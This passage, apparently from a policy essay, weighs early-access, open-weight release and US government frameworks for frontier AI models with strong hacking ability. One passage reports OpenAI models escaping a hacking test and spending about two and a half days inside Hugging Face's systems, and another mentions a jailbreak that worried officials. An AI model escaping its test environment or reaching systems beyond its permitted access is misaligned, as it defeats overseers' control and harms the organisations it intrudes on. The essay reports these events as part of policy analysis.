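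Anthropic's list worked well for products whose makers were on it and could update them automatically. It worked less well for volunteer projects, which have not yet patched most of the flaws Anthropic reported, and for organisations that had to wait, as smaller cloud companies did with Spectre. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that it also left out software the US government develops for itself, which only the government can fix.

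Giving more people early access lets more of them look for flaws, but it adds little protection if they all report to the same overworked maintainers. It helps more when the new recipients can themselves change the code or protect the machines.

The number of recipients given early access has little direct effect on how long protection lasts. Z.ai decided when to publish GLM-5.3 regardless of who had access to Mythos Preview. Adding recipients could shorten the lead somewhat, since more users means more opportunities for distillation. It matters more whether recipients get a rolling lead, as Anthropic now offers qualifying security professionals.

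### Should everyone be able to download the model?

Supporters of open-weight release think it helps more defenders than any early-access list can. They cite a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models escaped from the test and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests, according to the policy organisation Aspen Digital. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Its chief, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

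Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, thinks this is overstated. Papadatos argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in its test, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test.

The break-in is good evidence that defenders need a model that will not refuse them in an emergency. But a developer could meet that need by approving companies for a less restricted version before an attack, without giving the model to everyone. Hugging Face was investigating an attack that had already happened, so its experience is weak evidence that open models help defenders repair flaws before an attack. It also specialises in AI, so it could run a very large model at short notice, which few hospitals could do.

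Open release therefore gives many more organisations access, but adds less coverage than one might expect from the number of downloads. It also ends the head start, so any lasting protection has to come from repairs made before the release and from what defenders do with the model afterwards. Its main advantage for lasting protection is that no supplier or government can take away a downloaded model. Aspen Digital notes that organisations now have to plan for losing access to closed models.

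The case for restricting access also weakens with time. Once attackers can download an equivalent model, withholding the closed one from defenders no longer keeps the capability scarce. Attackers have been able to download an equivalent of Mythos Preview since August.

### Defenders have more to search

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, observes that the most powerful AI capabilities increasingly need a lot of computing power each time someone uses them. If this continues, even defenders with access to the best models may be unable to pay to use them across everything they own, while attackers can still afford to use them on the part they choose to attack.

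Suppose searching one of a company's systems costs $1,000 with a small model. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so searching the same system with a model like Mythos would cost about $25,000.

| Searcher | Model | Systems searched | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Small | 1,000 | $1 million |
| Company | Leading | 1,000 | $25 million |
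| Company | Leading | 40 | $1 million |
| Attacker | Leading | 10 | $250,000 |

With $1 million, the company can search everything with the small model or 4 percent of its systems with the leading one. If an attacker picks ten systems at random, the chance that the company has searched none of them with the leading model is about 66 percent (0.96^10 ≈ 0.66). The company can improve its odds by starting with the systems easiest to reach from the internet, but an attacker would probably start there too.

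The argument is much weaker for shared software. If 1,000 companies use the same program, its maker can search it once for $25,000, or $25 per company. This is a good reason to give software makers access first. But the maker's search doesn't cover each company's own code, network settings and forgotten passwords, which nobody else can search for it. For those, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the government to secure access to cheaper models as well as the best ones.

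CNAS adds that mistakes hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a few machines can move on to the next target, but a hospital cannot accept a defensive tool that sometimes shuts down its equipment. Hospitals therefore need more time to test, even if they get the model on the same day as everyone else.

### Getting protection to weak organisations

Ee and Kraprayoon object that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into protection where people need it most. They propose a government-backed effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines quickly.

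The government could start by helping cloud and security companies, which have many customers, or services whose failure would do the most harm, such as water and electricity. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest also considering how long repairs would take. A well-protected power grid might be working again within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days to repair.

Next, developers and operators would turn the models into usable tools. National laboratories could supply simulated control systems for testing, so that a faulty tool would not shut off anyone's water. Security companies have little incentive to design products for small utilities, so the government could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard.

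Finally, engineers would go to these organisations and install the tools. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a proposal for a national programme, like the public service scheme AmeriCorps, to train people for this work and send them to places that cannot afford specialists.

The main difficulty is that most of the tools would arrive after attackers had a comparable model. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that training skilled staff could take years, and the Mythos Preview head start lasted 140 days. The tools would still be useful after that, but the delay makes the proposal a better argument for steady public funding than for restricting a model. Much of the work could also begin with models that are already public, as the repairs with Claude Security did.

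This proposal improves coverage the most because it targets organisations that other approaches tend to miss. Its protection could also last, since trained staff and an accurate list of equipment remain useful when attackers' models improve. But nobody has tried it on this scale, and a tool that only finds more flaws could make things worse. Aspen Digital warns that defenders who get models without people to check the results will receive "noise without signal".

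Parts of the idea appear in current plans and proposals. OpenAI intends to reach small hospitals, schools and water utilities through security companies and government-supported programmes. CSIS wants Congress to fund repairs in open-source software, small businesses and local utilities.

### Early access for the US government

In June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order directing CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the leading models where appropriate. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

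Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. Those 30 days are a head start for the government, not the partners. The order sets no minimum period between the partners' access and public release. Even if software makers had the full 30 days, that would be only a third of the conventional 90-day disclosure period.

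The order rules out mandatory licensing, but the government soon intervened more forcefully:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores its models |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
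| 14 July | The government announces the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle |
| 31 July | Date on the voluntary framework |

The June restriction barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the two models, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 had been available to the public, but only Anthropic's security partners had Mythos 5, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government therefore took the better model away from defenders for 19 days. They may have been able to go back to Mythos Preview, which the restriction did not mention.

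Aspen Digital reports that officials worried about a jailbreak, a way to bypass the models' safeguards. When the restriction ended, Anthropic described testing the same jailbreak on less capable commercial models, which cast doubt on how much the restriction had achieved. Neither the government nor Anthropic has shown that anyone used the 19 days to protect more systems.

The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these interventions made the framework voluntary in name only. A White House official denied approving companies' releases, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

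The framework is secret, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models. It therefore cannot delay an open-weight equivalent like GLM-5.3, which limits its effect on how long protection lasts.

After the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the AI framework records, the government withheld all 60 pages it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of these records, which includes 28 messages to AI companies identifying partners cleared for early access. The messages are dated from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before the date on the framework. Officials say the names came from confidential customer lists. The developers therefore probably suggested many of the partners.

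It may be reasonable to keep the names of companies with access secret, since a list would help anyone who wanted to steal a model. Secrecy about the selection criteria or the number of flaws repaired is harder to justify. CSIS supports the 30-day review but wants the process to be as transparent as possible.

### The costs of restricted access

Restricted access also gives recipients advantages unrelated to security, because these models are good at many kinds of work. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical government that gives one political party early access before an election and denies it to the other. Outsiders would find such favouritism hard to detect without published criteria. Unequal access is easier to justify when recipients repair software that everyone uses than when they protect only their own networks.

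Outsiders also cannot check a developer's claims about a model they cannot use. Independent testers can partly solve this by publishing their results, as AISI did for Mythos Preview. The US has been less open. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a report that officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models. CAISI still published its assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with AISI in July, so the pause was not complete.

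Delay is the most visible drawback of limiting access. The public, including any defenders who were not on an access list, waited about two weeks for GPT-5.6 and lost Fable 5 for 19 days. Such delays are easier to justify if the chosen recipients use the time to make repairs that protect everyone else.

### Has the choice of recipients made a measurable difference?

Nobody has shown that the choice of who gets early access has affected how long protection lasts. Anthropic's dashboard counts patches but not the machines they protect. OpenAI describes whom it wants to reach but doesn't count the systems it has protected, and the US government has not even released its list of recipients. A programme could double its membership without protecting any more machines.

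The closest thing to evidence is that companies that own their code patch faster, which suggests that recipients' staff and authority matter a great deal. But this does not show what those companies gained from being chosen for early access.

Anthropic could learn more by comparing its original partners with those that joined when it expanded the programme in June. It could use a newer model to search both groups' software as it stood just before the expansion, count the serious flaws, and check how many machines had the patches. The original partners might do better just because they were richer, so choosing at random among equally suitable applicants would make the test fairer. Some applicants would have to wait, as in any programme with limited places.
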